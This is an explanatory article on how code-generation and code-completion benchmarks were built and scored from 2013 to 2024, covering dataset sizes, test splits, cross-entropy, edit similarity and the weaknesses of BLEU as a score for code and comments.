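# Benchmarks for code-generating models, 2013 to 2024: from similarity scores to running the code, and what larger datasets changed

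## What is a code benchmark, and what does it mean for one to grow?

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models that write, complete, describe, find or repair code. Most of these are language models, programs trained on large amounts of text or code to predict the next word or symbol. Every model gets the same tasks and is scored by the same rule, so the scores are, in principle, comparable.

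Between 2013 and 2024, some of the datasets behind these benchmarks grew from a few thousand examples to millions. Scoring also moved, unevenly, from comparing a model's output with something a person had written towards running the output and checking what it does. The growth often did not improve measurement in the way that polling 10,000 people instead of 100 improves a poll, because the part of the dataset that grew was not the part used to measure models.

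Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, cite a professional standard in software engineering that requires a new benchmark to specify four things: the quality it measures, the metric that quantifies that quality, the measurement procedure, and the sample of tasks. A dataset supplies only the sample of tasks, so it is not a benchmark by itself.

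### One Java method and its comment

The basic terms are easiest to see on a small example, a method (a named piece of code) in the programming language Java, with the comment its programmer put above it:

```java
/** Returns the largest value in the array. */
int max(int[] values) {
    int best = values[0];
    for (int v : values) {
        if (v > best) best = v;
    }
    return best;
}
```

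Suppose the programmer has published this method on GitHub, a website that hosts the code of many software projects. A project's files and their history make up a repository. A researcher who downloads thousands of repositories has a corpus, a large collection of code that usually comes from public repositories. The researcher then divides the corpus into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which stays hidden from the model until scoring. Many researchers also set aside a small validation set for adjusting the model before the final scoring.

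The training and test code must not overlap, because a model trained on `max` can reproduce it from memory. In *Mining Source Code Repositories at Massive Scale using Language Modeling*, Allamanis and Sutton (2013) assigned each project entirely to training or to testing. They also found about 1,000 projects that shared part of their history with another project, and kept only the apparent originals so that test code would not leak into the training set.

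Now suppose the task is to describe the method in English. The model reads the code without its comment and writes, say, "Finds the maximum of an array." The researcher scores this description by comparing it with the programmer's comment, which serves as the reference answer. The comment is a proxy label because the programmer wrote it for colleagues, not as the answer to a test question. It is good for a proxy label, though it doesn't mention that the method crashes on an empty array. If the comment had been "see ticket 412", that would have become the reference answer unless a filter removed it.

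Researchers accept this because hiring annotators is expensive. Miceli Barone and Sennrich (2017), in *A parallel corpus of Python functions and documentation strings*, noted that datasets with descriptions written by hired annotators were accurate but small, from a few hundred examples to fewer than 20,000. They collected 150,370 examples by using docstrings, the descriptions that Python programmers attach to their own functions. *CodeExp* (2022) described hand annotation on the scale needed for training as economically infeasible, and paired 2,285,387 Python functions from about 55,000 GitHub repositories with their docstrings.

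Researchers can also mark an answer by running the code, which is called an execution-based test. If a model has to write `max` from its comment, they can call the model's function on the array 3, 9, 4 and check that it returns 9. A function that sorts the array and returns the last element passes, even though it looks little like the original.

### The tasks

Six tasks recur throughout this history, and the same method can illustrate all of them. *A Survey of Neural Code Intelligence* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes each task by its input and output.

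- In completion, the input is code up to some point, such as `if (v >`, and the output is the next symbol or the rest of the line.
- In summarisation, the input is the method and the output is a comment for it.
- In commit message generation, the input is the code before and after an edit, and the output is the short note that programmers file with a change, for instance "Fix max returning the minimum".
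- In retrieval, or code search, the input is a query such as "find largest number in array" and the output is a matching function from a collection.
- In bug repair, the input is faulty code, perhaps the method with `<` where `>` should stand, and the output is the corrected version.
- In generation, the input is a description in ordinary language and the output is the code.

Wan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Code Intelligence*, class code search as a similarity task because the model matches a query against existing functions. In most of the other tasks the model writes new text, which is largely why they are harder to score. A researcher can check where the right function ranks in a list of search results, but a comment or a method has many correct forms, and the reference answer is only one of them.

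Newer surveys also sort tasks by how much code they involve. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) has one level for statements, functions and classes, a second for whole repositories, and a third for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a job in many steps.

### Three meanings of "larger"

When researchers call a code dataset large, they may mean its training data, its test items, or the pool from which they chose the test items. These can grow separately, and they affect a score differently. CONCODE, a 2018 dataset for generating Java methods from descriptions, has a pool of about 33,000 GitHub projects, 100,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples.

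More training data gives a model more to learn from. Allamanis and Sutton's GitHub Java Corpus held 352 million lines of code, 100 times the scale of the earlier work they built on. *A Survey on Pretrained Language Models for Neural Code Intelligence* (Xu and Zhu, 2022) lists The Stack, which has 3.1 terabytes of code in 30 programming languages. A model trained on more code may well score higher on a benchmark, but its score is no more precise, because the benchmark has not changed.

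Adding test items to a benchmark reduces the effect of chance on the score. *Latent Predictor Networks for Code Generation* (Ling, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2016) introduced a dataset of 665 cards from the computer game Hearthstone, in which the model reads a card's text and writes the code that implements it. The test set has 66 cards. If the score is the share of cards reproduced exactly, each card counts for 1.5 percentage points, and a three-point gap between two models is a difference of two cards. In a test set of 2,000, each item counts for 0.05 points. But adding items doesn't fix a fault that affects all of them, such as a scoring rule that penalises correct comments for unusual wording.

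A larger pool gives researchers more kinds of project and more rare libraries to choose from, and enough material to discard bad examples. Whether the test set benefits depends on how they choose. The GitHub Java Corpus has 14,807 projects, but much of the later work used a 1% subset. *On-the-Fly Adaptation of Source Code Models using Meta-Learning* (2020) counts 38 projects in the test part of that subset. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2021) drew 3,000 unfinished lines from the same test files for the line-completion test in *CodeXGLUE*. A reader who sees "GitHub Java Corpus" above a column of results could easily assume that each number is based on 14,807 projects.

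Duplicates can also make a pool look larger than it is. Miceli Barone and Sennrich removed about a quarter of their 150,370 functions as duplicates, leaving 113,108 to divide between training, validation and test sets.

### Eighteen datasets, 2013 to 2024

The table below uses several scoring terms. BLEU scores an output from 0 to 1, often shown as 0 to 100, by how many short word sequences it shares with the reference answer. Exact match is the share of outputs identical to the reference. Cross-entropy is lower, and therefore better, when a model assigns higher probability to the actual next symbols. Mean reciprocal rank is higher when the right function appears nearer the top of the search results, and F1 balances false alarms against misses. "Tests" means running the code. For several of these datasets, researchers report pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k generated programs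 passes all the tests.

Several of the figures for executed datasets come from *Evaluation*, a set of university lecture slides (Fried, 2024). The figures for Defects4J come from *Defects4J* (Just, Jalali and Ernst, 2014). That dataset contains real bugs from five Java programs, and each bug has tests that expose it. Total size includes training data. A dash means the named source gives no separate figure.

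| Year | Dataset | Task | Total size | Test set | Scoring rule | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | GitHub Java Corpus | completion | 14,807 projects | 3,817 projects | cross-entropy | Allamanis and Sutton |
| 2014 | Defects4J | software testing, later repair | 357 bugs | 357 | tests | Just and colleagues |
| 2015 | Django | generation, one line at a time | 18,805 lines | 1,805 | BLEU | Ling and colleagues |
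| 2016 | PY150 | completion | 150,000 files | 50,000 files | accuracy on the next symbol | Lu and colleagues |
| 2016 | Hearthstone | generation | 665 cards | 66 | exact match, BLEU | Ling and colleagues |
| 2017 | Python docstring corpus | summarisation, generation | 150,370 functions | 2,000 | BLEU | Miceli Barone and Sennrich |
| 2018 | CONCODE | generation | 104,000 methods | 2,000 | exact match, BLEU | Lu and colleagues |
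| 2019 | Bugs2Fix | repair | 123,804 method pairs | 12,380 | exact match, BLEU | Lu and colleagues |
| 2019 | CodeSearchNet | search, summarisation | about 6 million functions | 52,561 for summarisation | BLEU for summarisation | Sun and colleagues; Lu and colleagues |
| 2021 | AdvTest | search | 280,634 pairs | 19,210 | mean reciprocal rank | Lu and colleagues |
| 2021 | WebQueryTest | search | 1,046 pairs | 1,046 | F1 | Lu and colleagues |
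| 2021 | HumanEval | generation | 164 problems | 164 | tests | Fried |
| 2021 | MBPP | generation | 974 problems | – | tests | Fried |
| 2021 | APPS | generation | 10,000 problems | – | tests | Fried |
| 2022 | CodeExp, mined part | summarisation | 2,285,387 pairs | – | – | *CodeExp* |
| 2022 | DS-1000 | generation, data science | 1,000 problems | 1,000 | tests | Fried |
| 2023 | SWE-bench | repair in whole repositories | about 2,000 problems | about 2,000 | tests | Sun and colleagues |
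| 2024 (preprint) | SWE-bench Multimodal | repair, with images | 619 problems | 619 | tests | Berndt and colleagues |

Mined collections can have millions of examples. The best-known datasets scored by running the code have between 164 and about 2,000 tasks, except APPS, which has 10,000. So as scoring became stricter, the datasets mostly became smaller.

The contrast is smaller in the test-set column. CONCODE has 104,000 examples but tests on only 2,000 of them, about as many as SWE-bench has altogether. Much of the older datasets is training data, because at the time a dataset had to include examples for training a model on the task as well as for testing it. Fried describes the datasets from before 2020 as fairly large, with training sets of their own. Later models were trained on enormous separate corpora, and researchers increasingly described the task in the prompt instead of training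 the models on it first. A benchmark could then leave out the training set and still measure models just as well.

The other reason is that running and testing mined code takes a lot of work. Allamanis and Sutton explained in 2013 that they did not even compile their corpus (translate it into a form that a computer can run) because most of the projects depended on a large and possibly unknown set of libraries and settings. Anyone who wants to run mined code has to solve that problem for every project, and then find or write tests. HumanEval's 164 problems were all written by hand also because the models it was built to test had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already contained solutions to problems from many sources. APPS probably avoided the limit because its problems come from programming contests and exercise sites, where problems normally come with test cases.

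Defects4J spoils any neat chronology. It had executable tests in 2014, before most of the BLEU-scored datasets in the table existed.

### CodeXGLUE: many datasets under one set of rules

By 2021 researchers had many datasets for testing a new model but no common way to use them. Some papers followed earlier work closely. *Abstract Syntax Networks for Code Generation and Semantic Parsing* (2017), for example, kept Ling and colleagues' split of the Hearthstone cards and used the same two metrics, so that readers could compare the results. Other datasets, such as Devign, a collection of 27,318 C functions that people had labelled as vulnerable to attack or not, came without an official split, so two teams could test on different functions and publish their scores as if they were comparable.

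Lu and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, answered this with CodeXGLUE, a suite of 14 datasets covering 10 tasks. They modeled it on GLUE, a similar suite for understanding English. Eight of the 14 datasets already existed, among them PY150, Bugs2Fix, CONCODE and CodeSearchNet. For each one the team fixed which examples were for training, validation and testing, and which metrics to use. For Devign they shuffled the functions and divided them 8:1:1. They also published results for three baseline models and invited others to submit theirs. The suite covers most of the tasks above but has no commit message task. It also covers translating between Java and C#, detecting copied or equivalent code, detecting security flaws, guessing a masked word in a program, and translating software documentation between human languages.

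Fixed rules made results comparable, but the version of a benchmark still matters. In the preprint of the suite, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021) describe 100,000 PY150 files for training and 50,000 for testing. In the published version, 5,000 of the training files are used for validation.

Lu and colleagues used rules to filter some poor comments out of CodeSearchNet, but the rules could not improve the remaining reference answers, which were still comments that programmers had happened to write. For WebQueryTest, by contrast, 13 developers judged whether a piece of code answered a real search query, producing 1,046 pairs. AdvTest, the suite's other search dataset, relies on existing comments and has 280,634 pairs.

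None of the metrics in CodeXGLUE involves running a program. One of its datasets, POJ-104, comes from a teaching website that judges students' programs by running them, but the CodeXGLUE task is to take one program and find others that solve the same problem, and the score depends on how the candidates are ranked. HumanEval appeared in the same year as CodeXGLUE.

Running the code has since become the most common way to judge answers, though it is far from universal. Cao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility*, examined 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025 and found that 257 (38.2%) check whether answers pass tests, while 193 use exact match. Lately, the fastest growth has been in the number of benchmarks. Researchers introduced 35 project-level benchmarks in 2024 and 97 in 2025.

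Prominent code benchmarks have individually stayed small. Berndt and colleagues looked at the nine coding benchmarks in the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published for their newest models as of October 2026. The largest has 1,865 tasks and the smallest 34, and five of the nine have 150 or fewer. Eight had enough documentation to check what ability they were meant to measure. The creators had stated that ability explicitly for two of the eight, and Berndt and colleagues had to infer it from the tasks for the other six.

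## What did larger corpora change about code completion scores?

Larger training corpora made completion models better at predicting unseen code, mainly because the models learned more names. The test sets also changed, most importantly in which lines researchers chose to test. The models in the older results, such as Codex and StarCoder, are long out of date, but how the scoring rules behaved on them still matters because researchers still use several of those rules.

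### Cross-entropy and perplexity

The first completion models in this history were n-gram models. An n-gram model treats code as a sequence of tokens, the smallest units of a program, such as `if`, `(`, `best` or `;`, and predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it. In a trigram model n is 3, so only the two preceding tokens matter. The probabilities come from counting in the training code:

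P(`NullPointerException` | `throw new`) = count(`throw new NullPointerException`) / count(`throw new`)

This ratio is zero for any sequence that never occurs in the training code, even a reasonable one. Researchers therefore use smoothing, which reserves a little probability for unseen sequences.

To score the model, they run it over M tokens of test code and average how improbable it found each one:

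H = −(1/M) × Σ log₂ P(tₘ | tₘ₋₂, tₘ₋₁)

Cross-entropy, H, is measured in bits per token. If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, and H is the average, 2 bits. Perplexity is 2 to the power of H, here 4, and can be read as the number of equally likely options for each token. A model that predicts every token with certainty has a cross-entropy of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

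Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, used cross-entropy to show that code is more repetitive than English. They trained n-gram models on 90% of the lines of a Java project and tested them on the other 10%. Cross-entropy was between 3 and 4 bits, compared with nearly 8 for English text. When they trained on one of ten projects and tested on another, cross-entropy was always higher than within a project. Each project has its own vocabulary and habits. Cross-entropy was also higher across kinds of software than within them. A later version of the paper, *On the Naturalness of Software* (2016), reports 3 to 4.5 bits within a group of Linux applications and medians of 5 to 5.5 bits across groups.

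### A hundred times more Java

Allamanis and Sutton wanted to know whether a much larger corpus could overcome these differences between projects. Their 352-million-line GitHub Java Corpus included only projects that someone had forked (copied to develop further) at least once, which served as a rough filter for quality. They trained a trigram model on 10,968 projects, with over a billion tokens, and tested it on the other 3,817.

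The model's cross-entropy averaged 4.9 bits. Allamanis and Sutton compared this with 6 bits, which they attributed to Hindle and colleagues, and wrote that the new model reduced perplexity by an order of magnitude. But a cross-entropy of 6 bits is a perplexity of 64, and 4.9 bits is a perplexity of about 30, so perplexity fell by slightly more than half. A tenfold drop would have required cross-entropy to fall by 3.3 bits.

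Even the twofold drop is hard to attribute to the size of the corpus, because the two teams tested on different code. The 6 bits probably come from Hindle and colleagues' tests across projects, which they showed in a chart. Compared with their 3 to 4 bits within a project, the larger corpus would look worse. Scores also depend heavily on the test code. Among Allamanis and Sutton's test projects, a small Android app made from a template scored 2.74 bits and a project consisting of a list of country codes scored 9.88, which are perplexities of roughly 7 and 940.

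Allamanis and Sutton's learning curves are better evidence, because the test projects stay the same while the training code grows from about a thousand lines to hundreds of millions. Cross-entropy fell by a broadly similar amount with each tenfold increase in code. They also trained a second version in which a placeholder replaced every identifier (a name in the code) and every literal (a value such as a number or piece of text). This version had to predict that a name came next, but not which name. It stopped improving after about 100,000 lines. The trigram model had by then learned all the syntax it could, and the full version's gains from the remaining 264 million lines came from names and literals.

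In one passage from a test project, predicting the right identifier was far harder than predicting that an identifier would come next. The model gave a 45.5% probability to some identifier coming next, but only about one in seven million to the right one, `doSubmit`. When Allamanis and Sutton restored one kind of name at a time, method names added about 0.2 bits per token, type names 0.5 and variable names 0.9. Only variable names became noticeably easier to predict as the corpus grew.

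### Names that are not in the training code

Programmers keep inventing names, which became a serious obstacle when researchers moved from n-gram models to neural networks. A conventional neural model chooses from a fixed list of tokens and can't produce one that is missing from it. In *Big Code != Big Vocabulary*, Karampatsis, Babii and colleagues (2020) counted more than 11 million different words in the training part of the Java corpus. A list of the 75,000 most frequent, a manageable number, lacked close to 80% of the different words in the test code. An earlier team had coped by training on 1% of the corpus, and the small subset used in CodeXGLUE comes from that work.

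Their solution was an open vocabulary, which lets the model build names from pieces. Byte-pair encoding starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in the training code, and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary. It repeats this thousands of times. Common words end up as one piece and rarer ones as several, so `setter` becomes `set` and `ter`. The model can spell out any new name, letter by letter if necessary. To keep the scores comparable with other models' scores, Karampatsis and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of the pieces to get the probability of the whole token.

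Researchers could now train a model on 13,362 projects instead of 107, about 90 times as many tokens, and test both versions on the same 38 projects. The neural model's cross-entropy fell from 4.77 to 3.15 bits, and to 2.40 with a larger network. Those figures correspond to perplexities of about 27, 9 and 5. The best n-gram model improved only from 2.57 to 2.49 bits with the extra code. It started lower because it had a cache, a memory of names that had recently appeared in the project under test. The cache is probably also why it gained so little, since much of what the extra data added was project-specific names.

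The neural model benefited from local code too. When Karampatsis and colleagues updated the version trained on 107 projects on each test file after it had made its predictions, its cross-entropy fell to 2.54 bits. Access to the project's other code improved the score more than a 90-fold increase in training data did. Cross-entropy figures are therefore comparable only if the models had the same test set and the same access to the project's code.

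The test set of 38 projects was large enough to detect a gain of 1.6 bits. It would be a weak basis for claims about 0.08 bits, although testing both versions on the same projects helps. For the trigram model of 2013, the standard deviation between test projects was 0.64 bits. With that much variation, an average over 38 randomly chosen projects has a standard error of about 0.1 bits, compared with about 0.01 bits for an average over all 3,817 test projects.

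### From the next token to a whole line

A model scores well on cross-entropy if it gives the right token a high probability, even if it ranks another token first. Programmers see only the suggestions, so researchers also measured how often those were right. In *Probabilistic Model for Code with Decision Trees*, Raychev, Bielik and Vechev (2016) used a method based on decision trees to predict elements of programs. The abstract on the SPLASH (2016) conference website reports precision above 82% for JavaScript and 69% for Python. The Python data became known as Py150, and the same group released a JavaScript counterpart, JavaScript-150k. According to ETH SRI's *py150 Dataset* page, the group removed copied projects and duplicate files from the Python data.

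The group released the Python programs both as source code and as syntax trees, which represent a program's grammatical structure. For CodeXGLUE, Lu and colleagues split the source code into tokens, removed the comments and emptied every text string longer than 15 characters. Their best model predicted 75.11% of the tokens correctly. This score isn't comparable with the 69% from 2016, which measured predictions of syntax tree elements rather than tokens, although both used Python code collected by the same group.

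Next-token accuracy, the share of tokens for which the model's first choice is right, also overstates a model's ability in two ways. First, the model is given the correct token after each mistake, so errors never build up. Second, a closing bracket counts as much as an identifier. Karampatsis and colleagues scored identifiers separately and found that their best model's mean reciprocal rank, applied here to lists of suggested tokens, was 0.65 for identifiers, compared with 0.83 for all tokens.

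For whole lines, Lu and colleagues used exact match and edit similarity. Edit similarity starts from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. *RepoCoder* (2023) gives the usual formula, where Y is the reference line and Ŷ the model's line:

ES = 1 − Lev(Ŷ, Y) / max(|Ŷ|, |Y|)

Lu and colleagues considered edit similarity critical for code completion because it measures how much effort a developer needs to correct a suggestion. The method `max` from the previous section shows where this measure fails. Suppose the model has to write the line inside the loop.

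| Model's line | What `max` then returns | Exact match | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if (v > best) best = v;` | the largest value | yes | 1.00 |
| `if (best < v) best = v;` | the largest value | no | 0.65 |
| `if (v < best) best = v;` | the smallest value | no | 0.96 |

Exact match rejects both the second line, which is correct, and the third, which is wrong. The third line has a much higher edit similarity than the second. Changing one character would repair it, but the developer first has to notice the mistake.

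The choice of measure can also change which test looks harder. In CodeXGLUE, the best model had a higher token accuracy on Java than on Python (77.13% against 75.11%) but a much lower exact match (26.43% against 39.65%). This must be partly because the Java completions were longer, averaging 10.5 tokens against 6.6 for Python, which left more room for error.

### Longer files and code in other files

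Three completion sets from 2023 gave models more code as context. In *LongCoder*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the Python test in CodeXGLUE gave models 478 tokens of context on average, while the average Python file on GitHub had 2,090. Their Long Code Completion set, LCC, has 10,000 test examples each for Python, Java and C#, with nearly 2,000 tokens of context on average. They removed files that closely resembled others and randomly chose lines to complete that had more than 512 tokens of code before them.

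A line that comes after 2,000 tokens may not depend on them. Guo and colleagues observed that completion relies largely on nearby code. Their model, built for long inputs, matched 17.88% of the Python lines exactly, compared with 16.55% for the best conventional model of similar size. OpenAI's Codex reached 39.65%, but it was about 100 times larger and its training data probably included the test files.

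To avoid that last problem, *RepoBench* (Liu, Xu and McAuley, 2023) took its test code from 1,669 repositories created after February 9, 2023, just after the cut-off date of a widely used training corpus. The model must predict the next line of a Python or Java file, with access to code from other files. In the hardest setting, the line contains the file's first use of something defined in another file. In a second setting, the file has already used that item, which gives the model a hint. In a third, the line doesn't depend on other files.

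RepoBench also includes a task in which the system first has to find useful code in the repository. On the Python version, Codex matched 33.15% of lines exactly when it had only the current file, and 37.11% with the best automatic search. With snippets picked at random, it matched 34.15%, although Liu and colleagues ran that test only once. Code from other files helped, but Codex could get most of its correct lines without it.

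Ding, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CrossCodeEval*, selected lines that should be much harder to complete from the current file alone. They replaced each import of the project's own code with an empty class and ran a program that reports undefined names. Every name it reported depended on another file. They kept only the first occurrence of each name in a file, so that the model couldn't copy an earlier use. They also discarded lines that appeared word for word elsewhere in the repository, and lines that a small model, StarCoderBase-1B, completed correctly from the current file alone. This left 9,928 examples from 1,002 recent repositories in Python, Java, TypeScript and C#.

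The larger StarCoder model matched 8.82% of the Python lines exactly when it had just the current file, and 15.72% when it also had code retrieved from the rest of the repository. Ding and colleagues estimated an upper limit by using the correct answer to search for relevant code, and the model then reached 21.01%. The models and prompts differ from those in RepoBench, so the gains are not strictly comparable, but the contrast is what one would expect from how the examples were selected. CrossCodeEval has less than a quarter as many examples as RepoBench's search-and-complete task, but it is the better test of whether a model can use other files. The filter partly explains the low scores, though, and because it was a StarCoder model, it may have lowered that family's scores slightly more than others'.

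Both benchmarks also show that the choice of metric can change the conclusion. In CrossCodeEval, retrieved code raised StarCoder's exact match on TypeScript from 6.35% to 8.31% but lowered its edit similarity from 51.22 to 44.87. In RepoBench, on Python with short prompts, the largest CodeGen model scored higher than Codex on exact match, 33.41% to 31.31%, but lower on edit similarity, 71.22 to 72.22. This comparison used 24,000 test lines, so the two-point gap in exact match is unlikely to be due to chance. More test lines would make both scores more precise but would not settle which model writes better code.

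### Running the completed code

Running the program is a more direct check, since the second line in the table above would pass a test of `max` and the third would fail. Execution-based tests came into code completion partly through infilling, in which the model writes the missing code between two given pieces. By 2022 researchers were removing lines from the solutions in HumanEval and running its tests on the completed functions.

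For whole repositories, *RepoCoder* used the projects' own unit tests, which check individual parts of the software, only when the model had to write a function body. It still scored single lines and calls to the project's functions by exact match and edit similarity. *Repoformer* (2024) reports all three measures. *ExecRepoBench* (2024) has about 1,200 examples from 50 Python repositories, about a twentieth as many repositories as CrossCodeEval. It reports edit similarity and pass@1, here the share of examples for which the model's single answer passes the tests.

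Similarity scores were still in use in 2024. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, the report on StarCoder's successor, used exact match, edit similarity and a version of BLEU adapted to code for its RepoBench results.

Similarity scores remain common in 2026. *Better Call Grep* (2026) studies models that write their own search commands to find relevant code in a repository. It scores the completed code much as Ding and colleagues did, comparing both the full text and the identifiers alone, to see whether the model picked the right functions and variables. *Balancing Latency and Accuracy of Code Completion via Local-Cloud Model Cascading* (2026) introduced StmtEval, a test set of 999 statements from 93 repositories. It cuts each statement at a random character, because programmers may ask for a completion in the middle of a word, and scores the result by exact match and edit similarity.

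*Green AI* (2026) runs tests on a set of small, self-contained tasks but uses similarity scores for RepoBench, because running that code would require resolving each repository's dependencies and building the complete software. Allamanis and Sutton gave much the same reason in 2013 for not compiling their corpus.

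## How does BLEU score code and comments, and when does it mislead?

BLEU counts the short word sequences that an output shares with a reference answer. Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced it in 2002 for machine translation, where its scores closely matched people's judgements of quality. Researchers then applied it to code and comments, mostly before anyone had checked whether its scores matched programmers' judgements. Later studies found that small differences in BLEU are poor evidence that one model is better than another, and that an incorrect program can easily outscore a correct one.

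BLEU was easy to adopt because mined corpora already supplied the reference answers and a short script could compute the score. The analogy with translation also seemed natural. *Code to Comment "Translation"* (Gros, Sezhiyan and colleagues, 2020) explained that a comment can be viewed as a restatement of the code in another language, and researchers who borrowed models from machine translation also borrowed its metric.

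### The formula

BLEU compares n-grams, from single tokens up to sequences of four. For each length n, the precision is

pₙ = (n-grams in the output that also occur in the reference) / (n-grams in the output)

The matches are clipped, which means that an n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference. Otherwise the output "the the the the" would have a perfect p₁ against any reference containing "the". The four precisions are then combined:

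BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The second factor is a geometric mean, so it is zero if any of the four precisions is zero. Precision doesn't measure what is missing from the output, so a model could score well by writing only a few tokens that were very likely to match the reference. The brevity penalty, BP, prevents this. It is e^(1 − r/c) when the output's length c is less than the reference's length r, and 1 otherwise.

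### A wrong loop and a correct line

Suppose a model has to add up the first n numbers of a Python list `a`, which has at least n elements, and `total` starts at 0. The reference has 14 tokens:

`for i in range ( n ) : total += a [ i ]`

One model writes the same loop with `range ( n - 1 )`, which leaves out the last number. Another writes `total = sum ( a [ : n ] )`, which is correct.

| | Wrong loop | Correct line |
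|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 16 | 10 |
| p₁ | 14/16 | 8/10 |
| p₂ | 12/15 | 1/9 |
| p₃ | 10/14 | 0/8 |
| p₄ | 8/13 | 0/7 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.67 |
| BLEU | 0.74 | 0 |

The two extra tokens in the wrong loop, `-` and `1`, keep only a few n-grams of each length from matching. The correct line shares most of its tokens with the reference, but only one pair of adjacent tokens, `a [`, and no sequences of three or four.

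BLEU allows several references per task, and a second reference that used `sum` would solve the problem here. But a mined corpus normally has one version of each function.

### The same output can have several BLEU scores

A score of zero for a partly matching output seems too harsh, so many implementations use smoothing, which replaces zero precisions with small positive values. One common version adds 1 to the numerator and denominator of p₂, p₃ and p₄. The correct line then scores 0.15, still far below the wrong loop's 0.76.

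Researchers also average BLEU over a test set in two ways. Sentence-level BLEU is the mean of the scores of the individual outputs. Corpus-level BLEU adds up the n-gram counts over the whole set and applies the formula once, so longer outputs have more influence. If the two programs above were the whole test set, the sentence-level score would be 0.37 without smoothing and 0.45 with it, while the corpus-level score would be 0.50.

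BLEU scores also depend on how the text is split into tokens. Gros and colleagues compared "calls function foo()" with "uses function foo()". If the brackets count as separate tokens, the two phrases share several longer sequences of tokens. This changes the score by more than 15 points on the 0 to 100 scale in one version of BLEU and by nearly 40 in another.

Gros and colleagues scored the same 5,000 pairs of Java comments with seven BLEU implementations from earlier work. The scores ranged from 21.2 to 24.8, a wide spread compared with the gains papers reported at the time.

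Shi, Wang and colleagues (*On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization*, 2021) found a much wider spread when they applied six BLEU variants to the outputs of five summarisation models. On one dataset, the same Deepcom summaries scored from 12.14 to 40.18. By Google's published scale for translations, the lower score means "hard to get the gist" and the higher means "high quality translations". The ranking of the models could also change with the variant. Astattgru beat CodeNN on corpus-level BLEU (27.11 to 26.04) but lost on the other five variants.

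Some of that spread came from software bugs. The unsmoothed variant used an old version of NLTK, a Python toolkit, that left zero precisions out of the geometric mean, so it did not penalize outputs that had no matching four-token sequence. CodeNN scored 51.98 with that version and 26.32 with later ones. A different bug, in NLTK 3.5, could produce a precision above 700% for very short outputs. Shi and colleagues reported that bug and supplied the fix. Two of their six variants relied on faulty code, but without those two, Deepcom's scores still ranged from 12.14 to 22.26.

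Careful authors used the same BLEU implementation to score all the models they compared. Others copied scores from earlier papers that had used a different one, so some published improvements may be due to differences between implementations.

Even with an agreed implementation, a BLEU score of 20 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Gros and colleagues estimated one without using a model, by pairing comments on different methods and scoring one comment as the output against the other as the reference. The methods were non-trivial Java methods from 1,000 large GitHub projects. Comments from different projects scored about 3 on average, and comments from the same project scored a few points more. Comments from the same class, a group of related methods, scored about 22. That was close to the best published results on some datasets, though the comparison is rough because the samples differ.

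Comments are also full of stock phrases such as "returns true if" and "creates a new". Gros and colleagues found that the most frequent three-word phrases contributed more to BLEU on comments than on ordinary translated English. A model can therefore raise its score by learning a few of these phrases, without describing the code any better.

### How large must a difference be before people agree?

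Shi and colleagues asked five annotators to rate how similar 300 generated summaries were in meaning to their references. For random groups of 100 summaries, the rank correlation with these ratings (Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order) was 0.65 for the best sentence-level BLEU variant and 0.37 for corpus-level BLEU. These correlations show which variant best captures similarity to the reference, but not whether the reference was a good description of the code.

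Roy, Fakhoury and Arnaoudova (2021), in *Reassessing Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Code Summarization Tasks*, assessed quality more directly by asking 226 annotators to rate summaries from five models for 383 Java methods. The annotators gave each summary an overall score from 0 to 100 and also rated its conciseness, fluency and content.

Five models make only ten pairs, too few to show how large a difference in metric score has to be to reflect a difference in the annotators' ratings. Roy and colleagues built synthetic models to get more pairs. They took one model's summaries and replaced a small share of them, such as 1% or 10%, with summaries from other models that the annotators had rated higher or lower. This gave them many pairs of slightly different models without more ratings. For each pair, they checked whether the difference was statistically significant in both the metric's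 scores and the annotators' ratings.

Improvements of less than 2 points were unreliable on every metric. Between 2 and 5 points, corpus-level BLEU was still unreliable, but two alternatives, METEOR and chrF, were highly reliable. Unlike BLEU, METEOR also measures how much of the reference the output covers, and chrF compares short sequences of characters instead of words.

*Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2022) applied much the same method to generated code. Its main dataset, CoNaLa, pairs questions from the programming site Stack Overflow with short Python answers, usually one line. Developers graded five models' answers to 472 questions from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem), with about 4.5 grades per answer. The table shows the averages, with the developers' grades converted to a scale of 0 to 100. TranX is an older code generation model, tested in three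 versions. CodeBLEU is a variant of BLEU for code, explained below.

| Model | BLEU | CodeBLEU | chrF | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNaLa baseline | 12.37 | 30.97 | 17.51 | 8.74 |
| TranX | 28.58 | 33.02 | 28.30 | 26.69 |
| TranX, extra training data | 31.48 | 34.07 | 31.14 | 35.22 |
| TranX, extra data and reranking | 33.14 | 34.33 | 32.67 | 40.10 |
| Codex | 33.04 | 46.58 | 42.84 | 59.85 |

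In the last two rows, Codex is level with the best version of TranX on BLEU, but developers rated it almost 20 points higher. The TranX models were trained on the dataset, while Codex saw only three examples in its prompt. TranX probably learned the dataset's style, and matching that style raises BLEU but matters little to developers. If so, BLEU is especially unfair to newer models, which researchers often test without first training them on the benchmark's dataset.

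Some individual scores were even stranger. For a question about concatenating the strings 'a', 'b' and 'c', the baseline model produced `set(['a','b','b'])`, which received a BLEU score of 48 even though it concatenates nothing and gets one of the letters wrong.

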